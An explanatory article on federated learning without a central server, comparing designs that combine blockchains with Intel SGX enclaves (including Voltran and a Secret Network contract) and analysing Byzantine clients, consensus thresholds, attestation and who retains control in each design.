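# Federated Learning Without a Central Server, Using Blockchains and Trusted Execution Environments to Resist Byzantine Clients

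## What federated learning, enclaves and ledgers each do

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties who do not want to share it. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only an update, which consists of the resulting model weights or gradients. The server combines the updates into a new global model, a step called aggregation. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones as the clients. Google later used it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also lists Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at WeBank as applications.

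The clients keep their data, but they still have to trust the server. One family of designs tries to remove the need for that trust by combining two technologies that were developed separately. The first is the trusted execution environment (TEE), processor hardware that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The isolated program and its memory form an enclave, which in these designs aggregates the clients' model updates. The second is the ledger, an append-only record, such as a blockchain, that several computers copy and agree on.

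### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, breaks a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the available clients, which become the participants for this round. A phone usually volunteers only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection.
2. The participants download the current global model and a training program.
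3. Each participant trains the model on its own data.
4. The server collects the updates and aggregates them.
5. The server changes the global model accordingly, and the next round starts from there.

According to the survey, training with phones as clients typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 participants per round. Training with hospitals or banks usually involves 2 to 100 clients, which stay online.

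The standard way of aggregating is federated averaging, or FedAvg. In step 3, participant $k$ starts from the global model $w_t$ and runs ordinary gradient descent on small batches of its data, repeating

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

for each batch $b$, where $\ell$ is the prediction error and $\eta$ the step size. It ends up with its own model $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average:

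$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

$S_t$ is the set of clients that reported, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is their total over $S_t$. If three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples return 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 for a model weight, the new global value is 0.2 + 0.9 + 2.4 = 3.5.

FedAvg reduces communication by having clients train for longer between exchanges. On the CIFAR-10 image benchmark, McMahan and colleagues reached 85% accuracy in 2,000 rounds, while plain gradient descent with one exchange per step needed 99,000. The gain shrinks when data are distributed differently from one client to another (non-IID). Their handwritten-digit network reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds on shuffled data, but needed 229 when most clients held only two of the ten digits. Honest clients with different data also send different updates, which makes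 it harder to tell an unusual honest client from a malicious one.

In practice, some clients drop out of a round or report too late. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system, in which 6% to 10% of participants dropped out on average. The server therefore invited 130% of the number it wanted, stopped when enough had reported and ignored the rest. If too few reported in time, it abandoned the round. In one set of logs, the server rejected the results of 22% of client sessions because the reporting window had closed by the time they finished training and reported.

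### What a central server can do

The simplest problem with a central server is that it can fail, and good engineering helps a lot with this. In Google's system, for example, if the process managing a round crashes, another process restarts the round from the last committed model. But one organisation still runs all the processes, and it can stop the training or do worse.

In federated learning, a central server can read the updates that clients send. Security researchers call a server honest-but-curious if it follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can, and malicious if it may do anything. Even an honest-but-curious server can cause harm. McMahan and colleagues noted that for a simple text model with one input per vocabulary word, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues,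 2022) cites later attacks that rebuilt images pixel by pixel, and text word by word, from a small part of a client's model. One defence is Secure Aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates.

A malicious server can also alter the result by publishing something other than the average, or by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. A client sees only its own update and the new global model, so it cannot recompute the average.

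Finally, the server chooses which clients take part, a power that is easy to overlook because using it is part of the server's ordinary job. Wu and colleagues simulated 100 clients training an image classifier, with a server that picked 50 of them and avoided 25 that held pictures of trucks. The resulting model was bad at recognising trucks, although every update in the average was genuine. A server that admits only one client receives that client's update as the "average". In Google's logs, an honest server rejected about a fifth of finished work, so a client whose update goes missing has little reason to suspect anything.

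### Two problems with one name

A machine or a person is Byzantine if it can behave arbitrarily, including maliciously and in collusion with others. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals, some of them traitors, try to agree on a battle plan by messenger. In federated learning the term now covers two different problems, and solving one does not help with the other.

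The first problem is malicious clients. This is what *FedGuard* (2025), a recent defence against such clients, means by Byzantine attacks. A malicious client sends an update with the right format and the right length, and the numbers in it do damage. Averaging has no resistance to this whatsoever. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved it in a couple of lines. Take any rule that combines the clients' vectors $V_1, \ldots, V_n$ linearly, as $F = \sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ with non-zero weights. Let $U$ be whatever result the attacker wants. If the attacker is client $n$, it sends

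$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

and the sum comes out as exactly $U$. With ten clients of equal weight, the attacker sends ten times $U$ minus the sum of the other nine vectors. FedAvg is a rule of this kind, with $\lambda_k = n_k/n$. Hitting $U$ exactly requires knowing what everyone else sent, which Blanchard and colleagues allow the attacker to know. An attacker who only wants to wreck the model can manage without, by sending something enormous. In the pseudocode Bonawitz and colleagues give, the client even reports its own $n_k$, so it could inflate its weight too.

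The second problem is malicious nodes in the group of computers that keeps the record. One of them might send a neighbour a record showing that round 12 produced model X and send another a record showing that it produced model Y. A consensus protocol solves this by letting the nodes agree on the next entry even though some of them are faulty.

Researchers who study faulty clients and researchers who study faulty servers have each acknowledged leaving the other problem unsolved. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server and note in a footnote that one could be provided by state-machine replication, which runs the same program on several machines with the same inputs in the same order. Castro and Liskov (1999) introduced the best-known protocol of this type, PBFT, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, and warn that it does not stop a faulty client from writing garbage to a shared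 file.

If four honest nodes each receive the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 97 and average them, each node computes 25. The nodes agree unanimously and write 25 into the ledger. Consensus has worked correctly, but the model is useless because the update of 97 distorted the average.

Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways the nodes could also check the updates. The nodes could all repeat the training on the same data, but this removes the benefit of dividing the work, and in federated learning it would require clients to give up their data. The nodes could instead vote on a proposed update, but they cannot tell whether anyone computed it from real data. The remaining option is to use a robust aggregation rule, such as Krum or the median, which compares the updates with one another and limits the influence of outliers.

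### Enclaves

Most of the enclave-based designs use Intel SGX, a TEE built into some Intel processors. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks everything else on the machine from reading or changing it. The host (the machine, its operating system and its operator) runs the enclave, but nobody has to trust it with the contents.

A remote client cannot see any of this, so it relies on remote attestation for evidence. SGX identifies an enclave by a hash (a short fingerprint) of what was loaded into it, and the hardware signs a statement containing that hash. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. It then agrees on an encryption key with the enclave and uses it to encrypt its update, so the host carries only ciphertext.

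Even when the hardware has no flaws, attestation typically proves only that a particular binary is running, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes. Someone still has to establish that the binary protects privacy, for example by publishing the source code and a build process that gives anyone the same binary. A client that skips this step can't tell what the attested program does with its data.

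An enclave loses its internal state in a crash, so it needs to save anything important outside. It does this by sealing, which means encrypting its state with a key tied to its own identity and giving the file to the host for storage. The host cannot read the file or edit it undetected, but it can return an older copy, which is called a rollback. Sealing alone does not prevent rollbacks. The enclave also cannot force the host to deliver messages. Wu and colleagues treat the host's control over the enclave's inputs and outputs, and over its saved state, as fundamental limits of TEEs in general.

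Enclave memory is also limited. *Voltran* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports that most versions of SGX reserve 128 or 256 MB. An enclave that needs more must encrypt pages and move them to ordinary memory, which is slow. The language model in McMahan and colleagues' largest experiment had about 4.95 million parameters, or roughly 20 MB at four bytes each, so six updates would nearly fill 128 MB. FedAvg can get around the limit by adding each update to a running total and then discarding it. A rule that compares updates with one another can't do that so easily. The 128 and 256 MB limits apply to older SGX hardware, and Intel's later server processors allow far more.

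### Ledgers

A blockchain groups its entries into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the one before. Changing an old block changes its hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next block. Many nodes hold copies, so a forger would also have to get the other nodes to accept the change. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Trust and Privacy in Distributed Networks*, distinguish permissionless chains such as Bitcoin, which anyone can join, from permissioned ones such as Fabric, which admit known members. Permissioned chains often run PBFT or a simpler protocol called Raft. Raft tolerates nodes that crash but not nodes that send false messages, so a system built on a blockchain is not necessarily Byzantine-tolerant.

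Most blockchains can also run programs called smart contracts, which the nodes execute or verify according to agreed rules. In principle, a smart contract could replace the federated server by registering clients, collecting their updates, averaging them and publishing the result. *FedStrategist* (2025), a proposal for choosing aggregation rules dynamically, notes that smart contracts can automate agreed rules, but that flaws in the contracts can cause catastrophic losses.

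When an ordinary smart contract aggregates updates, every node repeats the computation so that the nodes can check one another, and on many chains users pay for the repetition. Wang and colleagues consider this impractical for federated learning. A more serious problem is that the nodes can see whatever the contract processes, and on a public chain everyone can. This problem is older than blockchains. Castro and Liskov wrote in 1999 that replicas need unencrypted data to work efficiently, and that one faulty replica may leak it. Aggregating in a contract is therefore worse for privacy than using a single server, because dozens of machines can read the updates instead of one.

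### How many faulty nodes a ledger can stand

A distributed system can usually reach agreement only if fewer than a third of its participants are faulty or malicious. Lamport and colleagues proved that this limit holds when messages are unsigned. Castro and Liskov explain why it also applies on a network like the Internet, where messages can take arbitrarily long.

Let $n$ be the number of nodes and $f$ the number that may be faulty. A node cannot wait to hear from everyone, since the $f$ faulty ones might stay silent for ever, so it must be able to act on $n - f$ replies. But perhaps the silent nodes are honest and merely slow. In that case $f$ of the replies it did get come from faulty nodes, which leaves $n - 2f$ honest replies. These have to outnumber the faulty ones, so $n - 2f > f$, and therefore $n > 3f$. The smallest group that works is

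$$n = 3f + 1.$$

PBFT accepts an entry when $2f + 1$ nodes back it. Any two groups of that size share at least $f + 1$ nodes, so they share at least one honest node, which does not back two conflicting entries.

Trusted hardware reduces the number of nodes needed to tolerate faulty ones. A faulty node is dangerous because it can send conflicting messages to different nodes, which researchers call equivocation. *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (2021) gives an example with three nodes, in which A is faulty and leads the vote. A sends one proposal to B and a different one to C, and votes for both. B and C each count two votes out of three, so they accept different entries.

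Now give every node a small trusted component that signs messages and numbers them, and never uses a number twice. B and C accept only one message per number and insist on having no gaps. A can no longer put two different proposals under the same number, and if it withholds a numbered message, the others stop listening to it. With equivocation out of the way,

$$n = 2f + 1$$

nodes are enough. Two groups of $f + 1$ may now share only a single node, possibly a faulty one, but that node cannot contradict itself unnoticed. To survive one faulty node a ledger needs three nodes instead of four, and to survive five it needs 11 instead of 16. There is a saving in messages as well: *DuoBFT* (2020) compares PBFT with MinBFT, a protocol that uses such a component, and PBFT needs one more phase of communication.

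Gupta and colleagues objected in 2023 that a system with only $2f + 1$ nodes may leave a user waiting. The user wants $f + 1$ matching replies to be sure of a result, but only $f + 1$ nodes need to have processed the request, and $f$ of them could be faulty and not reply. Bessani, Correia and colleagues replied in *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) that PBFT-type protocols have the same problem whenever users wait for $n - f$ replies, with or without trusted hardware, and that it can be fixed without adding nodes. Several of them designed $2f + 1$ protocols, so they have a stake in the answer, but their point about PBFT seems right.

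A more serious reservation concerns the hardware. *Not eXactly Byzantine* (Leinweber and Hartenstein, 2025), whose protocol runs on $2f + 1$ nodes, explicitly assumes that a TEE may crash but does not misbehave in any other way. If an attacker breaks a node's TEE, the node can equivocate again. Castro and Liskov assumed that nodes fail independently, and recommended different operating systems and different administrators to make that true. Nodes that all rely on one make of processor don't fit that assumption very well.

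These thresholds all apply to ledger nodes. The number of malicious clients a system can tolerate depends instead on the aggregation rule, so adding ledger nodes does not increase it. Krum, for instance, requires $n > 2f + 2$, where $n$ is now the number of participants in a round and $f$ is the number of those that are malicious.

### The division of labour

| Part | What it contributes | What it lacks alone |
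| --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave | Keeps individual updates secret and runs the agreed code correctly | Control over what the host delivers, a way to tell whether its saved state is the latest, and any defence against harmful updates |
| Ledger | Gives everyone the same record and carries it from one round to the next | Secrecy, cheap computation, and any defence against harmful updates |
| Robust rule | Limits what a minority of malicious updates can do | A machine that will run it faithfully and keep the updates private |

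The enclave and the robust rule depend on each other more than the table shows. Krum measures distances between individual updates, so it needs them unencrypted. Secure Aggregation in its basic form gives the server only a sum, which hides malicious updates along with honest ones, and an ordinary smart contract would expose the updates to every node. An enclave can decrypt the updates, compare them and release only the result. Wang and colleagues give this as a main reason for using an enclave, since existing filtering methods can then run on unencrypted updates without slow cryptography.

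The ledger can help a restarted enclave detect that its saved state is out of date. If each round leaves an entry that the host cannot erase, the enclave can compare its saved state with the latest entry and refuse to continue if that state is old. This works only if the enclave sees the current ledger, which it reaches through the host. Client updates also pass through the host. If the host lets through mostly malicious updates, the robust rule receives a set that lacks the honest majority it depends on.

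## Where aggregation runs and how a training round proceeds

Designs that combine enclaves with a ledger differ mainly in which machines run the enclaves. *Blockchain-based Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kalapaaking, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) puts an enclave in every ledger node, and every node averages all the updates. *Robust Blockchain-Based Federated Learning* (Akram, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) writes the aggregation as a smart contract on Secret Network, a public blockchain that runs its contracts inside enclaves. In Wang and colleagues' Voltran, a separate group of machines runs the enclaves, and an ordinary blockchain checks and stores the results. All of these designs remove the central server, but each still gives some party part of the power the server had.

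### An enclave in every ledger node

Kalapaaking and colleagues describe a group of warehouses whose cameras recognise boxes of clothing. The cameras are too weak to train a model, so each warehouse has a local computer, called an edge server, that trains one and acts as the client. A round goes as follows:

1. Each edge server trains the current global model on its own pictures, encrypts the result and sends it to every ledger node.
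2. Each node passes all the updates to the enclave on its own processor. The enclave decrypts them and combines them with FedAvg.
3. The enclave signs the new global model. Another enclave on the same machine, the quoting enclave, turns this into a quote, a signed statement that other machines can verify.
4. The nodes exchange quotes and verify them with the help of Intel's online attestation service.
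5. The nodes compare hashes of their global models. If most of the hashes match, the nodes add that model to the blockchain, and the edge servers download it.

Because every node performs the whole aggregation, one node that crashes or returns a wrong result does little damage. The repetition creates a lot of traffic, though. The largest network in the experiments, VGG-16, has about 138 million parameters by Kalapaaking and colleagues' count, or 552 MB at four bytes each. With 40 clients and 20 nodes, the highest numbers they tried, one round would require 800 model deliveries totaling about 440 GB, compared with 22 GB for a single server.

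The hashes match only if all the nodes average exactly the same updates. If one warehouse's update reaches half of the nodes in time and the other half too late, honest nodes compute two different averages, and neither has a majority. The order of addition can also matter, since computers round the result of each step and a different last digit gives a completely different hash. State-machine replication avoids this by making the nodes agree on the inputs before they compute anything. Kalapaaking and colleagues instead assume that every node receives the full set of updates. In their description, a majority of matching hashes is enough to add a model, but their pseudocode requires all the hashes to match, which would let a single faulty node block every round.

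The hosts can probably also read the updates. Each edge server agrees on an encryption key with "the blockchain network", but it is unclear which program holds the network's copy. The node then encrypts each update for its own enclave, with a key the two share. The enclave removes only this layer of encryption before averaging, so the node must already have had the update in readable form. Kalapaaking and colleagues write elsewhere that decryption happens inside the enclave, but their specified procedure doesn't achieve this. Wang and colleagues also criticise the framework for leaking data to the ledger nodes.

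The same gap lets a host change the result. It can encrypt any numbers with the shared key, and the enclave will average them correctly and sign the outcome. Intel's service confirms the quote because a genuine enclave ran the agreed program. If most hosts agree on the same altered updates, their hashes match and the false model enters the blockchain, even though every processor works as designed. To prevent this, each client would have to attest the enclaves itself and share a key directly with each one, but in this protocol only the nodes check attestations.

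Kalapaaking and colleagues measured speed and accuracy but did not test any attacks. Aggregating inside SGX was modestly slower, by about 1.3 seconds on average. For 40 copies of VGG-16, it took 21.8 seconds instead of 19.1. They also report that accuracy fell by 2.1 to 2.9 percentage points when they used SGX, which is strange because an enclave does the same arithmetic as any other program. Wang and colleagues found differences of less than one point between Voltran and ordinary federated learning, so the loss probably comes from something in Kalapaaking and colleagues' set-up rather than from enclaves themselves.

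### A contract on a chain of enclaves

Secret Network also repeats the aggregation in many enclaves, but the blockchain does this itself, so Akram and colleagues only had to write the contract. Holders of the network's currency vote for up to 100 delegates. The delegates with the most votes become validators, the nodes that produce and approve blocks. At least two thirds of the validators must agree on each block. According to Secret Network's documentation, every validator uses an SGX processor and processes every transaction.

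Secret Network, a live public blockchain, has required a TEE in every ledger node since 2020, according to *$SCRT is Moving to Arbitrum* (2026), an announcement by SCRT Labs, the company that developed the network. Wang and colleagues' claim that this requirement is impractical therefore seems too strong.

In Akram and colleagues' design, a round proceeds like this:

1. A client fetches the latest global model, trains it on its own data and converts the parameters to whole numbers, because Secret Network's contracts work only with integers.
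2. The client encrypts its update with a key that it shares with the network and submits it as a transaction, in several segments if it is long. It attaches the current round number and the hash of the transaction that produced the global model it started from.
3. The contract, running in the validators' enclaves, decrypts the update and adds it to a list called the buffer. Each client gets one submission per round, even if the contract rejects it.
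4. When the buffer is full, the contract applies a robust aggregation rule (Krum, trimmed mean or median), stores the new global model and empties the buffer.

The client pays the fee for its own submission, and the contract's owner pays for the aggregation. The buffer must have room for updates from at least half of the authorised clients. With ten authorised clients, for example, the contract could aggregate as soon as five updates have arrived, and the sixth would count towards the next round. Clients can therefore work at their own pace. A slow client may start from an older global model, and the contract can use the transaction hash to check that this model is recent enough.

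This arrangement also avoids the mismatched averages that could undermine Kalapaaking and colleagues' vote. The validators agree on the order of transactions, so every enclave runs the contract on the same updates in the same order. Using whole numbers also helps, because every processor adds them identically.

A client shares its key with the network as a whole and doesn't attest each validator. Attestation happens when a node joins. In Secret Network's *Full Node Boostrap* procedure, the new node checks the attestation of the network's original node and then produces one for its own machine. The validators' enclaves share a secret, the consensus seed, and each node keeps a sealed copy on disk so that it can restart. Hosts can't read the seed, but every validator holds it, so an attacker could try to steal it by breaking an enclave on any of dozens of machines.

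Anyone on the network, including people who have no part in the training, can query the latest global model and the list of authorised clients. Hospitals that train a model together might not want strangers to have it or to know which hospitals took part. Voltran, by contrast, keeps the global model encrypted on the chain.

### Ekiden and enclaves outside the chain

Before Voltran, *Ekiden* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed moving enclaves off the ledger nodes for smart contracts in general, and Wang and colleagues cite it as an inspiration. Cheng and colleagues wanted to stop every node from repeating every computation. They report that adding two numbers a million times in an Ethereum contract cost $26.55 in August 2017, roughly 100 million times the price on a rented cloud computer.

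Ekiden runs contracts on compute nodes, which have enclaves, and maintains the blockchain on consensus nodes, which use ordinary hardware. A client encrypts its input and sends it to a compute node. The node fetches the contract's encrypted state from the blockchain and loads it into its enclave with the input. The enclave decrypts both, runs the contract and encrypts the new state. The consensus nodes check an attestation of this work and store the new state without repeating the computation. A single compute node can handle a request. Cheng and colleagues tried Ekiden on programs that included a credit-scoring model and a medical-diagnosis model.

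Any compute node can take over from any other, because the state is on the chain. But then every enclave that runs a contract needs the contract's keys, and a machine that stored all the keys would be an obvious target. Cheng and colleagues give this job to a key-management committee, none of whose members knows the long-term key. The key is a number $s$, and member $i$ holds only a share $s_i$. In period $t$, after checking that an enclave really runs the contract, member $i$ sends it the value $H(t)^{s_i}$, where $H$ maps the period to an element of a mathematical group. The enclave combines enough of these values into a short-term key:

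$$k_t = \prod_i \left(H(t)^{s_i}\right)^{\lambda_i} = H(t)^{\sum_i \lambda_i s_i} = H(t)^s$$

The numbers $\lambda_i$ are known coefficients that turn the shares back into $s$. Suppose $s = 5$, and the members' shares are points on the line $5 + 2x$. The member at $x = 1$ holds 7 and the member at $x = 2$ holds 9. Their coefficients are 2 and −1, and $2 \cdot 7 - 9 = 5$. The enclave gets $H(t)^5$ from $H(t)^7$ and $H(t)^9$ without anyone computing 5. A single share doesn't reveal $s$, since a line through one known point can cross the vertical axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers, and curves instead of lines when more than two members must cooperate.

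An attacker who steals a short-term key can read messages only from a limited period. The committee also caps how many keys each compute node can request per period, which limits the damage if that node's enclave leaks.

### A round in Voltran

Voltran applies Ekiden's separation to federated learning. Execution nodes run the enclaves, and a committee elected from these nodes assigns the work. The task owner, the person or organisation that wants a model, supplies two programs. One decrypts and aggregates the updates inside an enclave. The other is a storage contract on the blockchain, which checks and keeps the results. Wang and colleagues call both programs smart contracts, although only the storage contract runs on the blockchain.

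A round uses several keys:

| Key | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, ssk | One client and one enclave, with a different key for each pair | Encrypts the client's update on its way to the enclave |
| Master key, msk | All the clients and the enclaves | Encrypts the global model, so that clients can read it from the chain |
| Verification key pair, vk | The enclave has the private half and the storage contract has the public half | Signs the result and lets the chain check the signature |

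To create a task, the owner sends the committee the enclave program, an initial model and a list of clients, and deploys the storage contract on the blockchain. The committee chooses one or more execution nodes based on the size of the model and the number of clients. It then writes a configuration file that lists, for each round, which clients take part and which enclave each should send its update to. A large model may need several enclaves, each aggregating part of it.

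Next, each client attests the enclaves it will use and agrees on a session key with each of them. If 50 clients each used four enclaves, they would need 200 attestations and 200 session keys before training starts. The committee also attests each enclave and uses the resulting session key to send the enclave its private signing key. The committee registers the matching public key with the storage contract, which accepts public keys only from the committee.

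The clients also agree on the master key msk. In one description, Wang and colleagues have the clients negotiate the key among themselves. In another, and in the formal protocol, the task owner takes part in the negotiation and can then read every global model. Wang and colleagues probably intended the second version, because in the formal protocol the owner also fetches a model from the blockchain and decrypts it.

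With the keys in place, client $i$ trains its model $m_i$ and sends the execution node two ciphertexts:

$$\mathrm{Enc}(\mathrm{ssk}_i, m_i), \qquad \mathrm{Enc}(\mathrm{ssk}_i, \mathrm{msk})$$

It adds the task's identifier and the round number. Inside the enclave, the program compares the client's round number with the one the committee gave it and aborts if they differ. It then decrypts the updates, optionally runs a test for malicious ones, and aggregates the rest into a global model $m_{\mathrm{glob}}$. The aggregation can be FedAvg or a robust rule, as the owner prefers. Finally the enclave encrypts and signs the result for round $r$:

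$$c = \mathrm{Enc}(\mathrm{msk}, m_{\mathrm{glob}}), \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(\mathrm{vk}_{\mathrm{private}}, (c, r))$$

Each client sends a copy of msk with its update, but the published enclave program does not compare the copies. A malicious client could send a different key, and if the enclave used that key, no honest client could read the new model. Comparing the copies or their hashes would easily fix this.

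The host submits $c$ and $\sigma$ to the storage contract as a transaction. The contract checks that the task's identifier and round number match its own and verifies the signature with the public key. If these checks pass, it stores the ciphertext under that round. The clients download the ciphertext, decrypt it with msk and start training again from the new global model.

The enclave has to sign the round number along with the ciphertext. Otherwise a host could take a ciphertext from an earlier round, with its valid signature, and submit it as the current result. In the enclave pseudocode the signature covers both, but in another passage Wang and colleagues describe a signature over the ciphertext alone, which would allow this replay. An implementation of Voltran therefore needs to follow the pseudocode on this point. The pseudocode for the storage contract sets the round counter to zero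 at the start and never increases it. An implementation has to add that step, and its details matter because the counter determines which results the contract will still accept.

The storage contract receives the model only in encrypted form, so it can't check whether the model was produced by averaging. It checks only that someone with the private signing key approved this ciphertext for this round. Whether the ciphertext contains an honest result depends on who has the key.

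### Why the chain doesn't check Intel's attestation

SGX processors can already sign statements about what an enclave did, but Voltran adds its own signing key so that a smart contract can check the signature. Wang and colleagues explain that the standard check of an SGX attestation required access to Intel's attestation service. Smart contracts have no dependable way to contact an outside service, and all the nodes that run a contract need to get the same answer. A contract can check an ordinary signature with only a public key, which it can store. In Kalapaaking and colleagues' framework, the nodes contact Intel themselves, but Wang and colleagues object that the outcome then depends on each node's own judgement instead of on a contract that runs automatically.

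But Ekiden had already dealt with this problem in 2018. Its compute node sends the attestation to Intel's service, which returns a signed verdict. The node forwards the verdict to the blockchain, where the consensus nodes check the signature with Intel's public key. Cheng and colleagues point out that the consensus nodes need neither trusted hardware nor contact with Intel. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on a relay, but the relay in Ekiden is the untrusted host, which can't forge Intel's signature. It can withhold the verdict, but a Voltran host can also withhold a result.

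Intel discontinued its old attestation service on 2 April 2025, so neither Ekiden nor Kalapaaking and colleagues' framework would work today exactly as published. SGX now supports only a newer method called DCAP, which lets third parties verify attestations themselves, according to Intel's current documentation. A verifier follows a chain of certificates back to Intel instead of asking Intel about each attestation.

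Smart contracts can now do this check on their own. *Demystifying remote attestation by taking it on-chain*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, demonstrates it for the old kind of attestation and, in a follow-up, for DCAP. The contract for the old kind stores Intel's public key and verifies the signature on the report. It then checks that the hash of the enclave's program and a short piece of data chosen by the enclave match the expected values. With the old service, as the post points out, Intel could have refused to confirm attestations for a particular application, which is a good reason to prefer DCAP.

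The method has moved beyond demonstrations. In October 2025, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2025) audited a system of contracts that verifies attestations from SGX and from TDX, Intel's newer TEE for whole virtual machines. Automata, which supplies such contracts, offers a full check on the chain and a cheaper check that uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it.

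Voltran's signature still has the advantage of taking much less work to verify than a full attestation. A designer can combine the two by having the enclave generate its own signing key and put a hash of the public key in the attestation's field for custom data. The contract verifies the attestation once, when the enclave joins, and accepts ordinary signatures from then on. No one outside the enclave has the private key, so the committee has no signing key to handle.

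Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, uses a similar system for enclaves in Amazon's cloud. A service called the registrar fetches each enclave's attestation, produces a zero-knowledge proof about it and enters the enclave's signing identity in a register on the chain. It also removes signers whose machines are offline. However, Base operates the registrar, and the system trusts only the signers the registrar has entered. Taking the signing key away from a central party is less useful when another central party decides which keys are accepted.

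### Who still has control

The table shows who keeps some of the central server's power in each design, assuming that nobody has broken an enclave.

| | Kalapaaking and colleagues | Akram and colleagues | Wang and colleagues (Voltran) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see individual updates | The enclaves, and probably the host of every ledger node | The enclaves of all validators | The enclaves that work on the task |
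| Who can halt training | Enough nodes to prevent a majority, or a single node under the pseudocode's rule | The contract's owner, or validators with more than a third of the stake | The committee, or enough ledger nodes to stop the chain |
| Who can forge a result | A majority of hosts, by changing the updates | Voters who approve a changed enclave program | The committee with the help of one client, or the task owner if it generates the signing key |
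| Which nodes need special hardware | All ledger nodes | All validators | Execution nodes only |

All the designs also depend on Intel, which makes the processors and vouches for their attestation keys. DCAP reduces Intel's involvement in daily operation, but Intel still issues the certificates and publishes signed lists of which processor versions are up to date. The Flashbots post found that an early contract for DCAP took these lists from the contract's owner without checking Intel's signature, so the owner could influence which enclaves counted as secure.

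In every design, hosts still control an enclave's inputs and saved state. Wu and colleagues point out that a host can use this control to influence which clients' updates count or to make the enclave aggregate again.

In Voltran, the committee does much of the server's job. It chooses the execution nodes, replaces those that stop responding and writes the file that lists each round's participants. A dishonest committee could leave out the clients that hold a certain kind of data, just as a dishonest server could. Wang and colleagues assume that the committee and its decisions are trustworthy, and they don't consider attacks in which someone gains a majority on it or joins it under many false identities. Because they trust the committee, they also set aside the chance that anyone uses the signing key to forge a signature.

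If that assumption fails and a dishonest committee has the private signing key, it can sign any ciphertext, and the storage contract will accept it because the contract checks the signature and not who submitted the transaction. The committee doesn't have msk, however, and Wang and colleagues' prototype uses AES-GCM, a form of encryption that lets clients detect ciphertexts made without the right key, so a fake would only stall training. But every client has msk. With one client's help, the committee could encrypt a model of its choice and sign the ciphertext, and the honest clients would start the next round from that model. Such help is plausible, since a Byzantine-tolerant design is meant for settings where some clients may be malicious.

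It is also unclear whether the committee generates the signing key. It does in most of the paper, including the committee's pseudocode. In the prose that introduces the formal protocol, the task owner generates the key instead, although the owner's pseudocode has no such step. In the formal model of SGX, a trusted third party generates it. If the task owner generated the key and also took part in agreeing on msk, the owner could forge a global model alone, and would be about as powerful as the server that Voltran replaces.

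As a remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest running the committee with a Byzantine-tolerant protocol and generating the key by threshold secret sharing, which Ekiden's committee also uses. No single member would then learn the key while the committee creates it. They only sketch this remedy, though. A Voltran enclave needs the complete private key to sign anything, so the shares still have to be assembled, preferably inside the enclave. It would be simpler for the enclave to generate its own key.

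The blockchain can also verify the aggregation without relying on a signature. In *zkFL-Health* (2025), a design for hospitals and research institutes, an untrusted operator runs the aggregator in an enclave, as in Voltran, but the blockchain checks a zero-knowledge proof of the aggregation. Stealing a signing key wouldn't let a thief produce a valid proof of a wrong sum, so the enclave is needed mainly for secrecy.

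Kalapaaking and colleagues' framework has no task owner or committee, so it looks the most decentralised, but they don't explain who admits new warehouses or ledger nodes. In practice some organisation would have to decide, and whoever could admit a majority of the nodes would control the vote.

Akram and colleagues write that their design prevents a single point of failure, and the network does carry on if a few validators go offline. But the contract's owner is still a single point of failure, because the owner can switch the contract off at any time or block queries, which stops clients from getting the global model. The owner also pays for each aggregation, so training presumably stops if the payments stop.

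The owner can also add and revoke clients, which may be a bigger risk than its power to switch the contract off because it is less visible. If a contract has ten honest clients and the owner adds ten of its own, the buffer must hold at least ten updates, half of the new total. If the owner's clients submit first, they fill a buffer of that size, and the next global model contains nothing from the honest clients. Krum and the median can't prevent this because every update comes from the owner, and neither can the network's consensus, because every validator is running the contract correctly.

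The blockchain's developer is another party to consider besides the contract's owner. Each Secret Network node stores the network's key in sealed form, and originally any program signed by the same developer could unseal it. In principle, the developer could have signed a program that printed the key. The upgrade in *Secret Network v 1.18* tied the sealed key to the exact enclave program, so that only code approved by the community could read it. SCRT Labs still had to sign each version of the enclave. In January, Secret Network (2026) announced that release 1.24 would drop this requirement and let other developers build versions without the company. The announcement also raised the possibility of later allowing validators without SGX, subject to a community vote.

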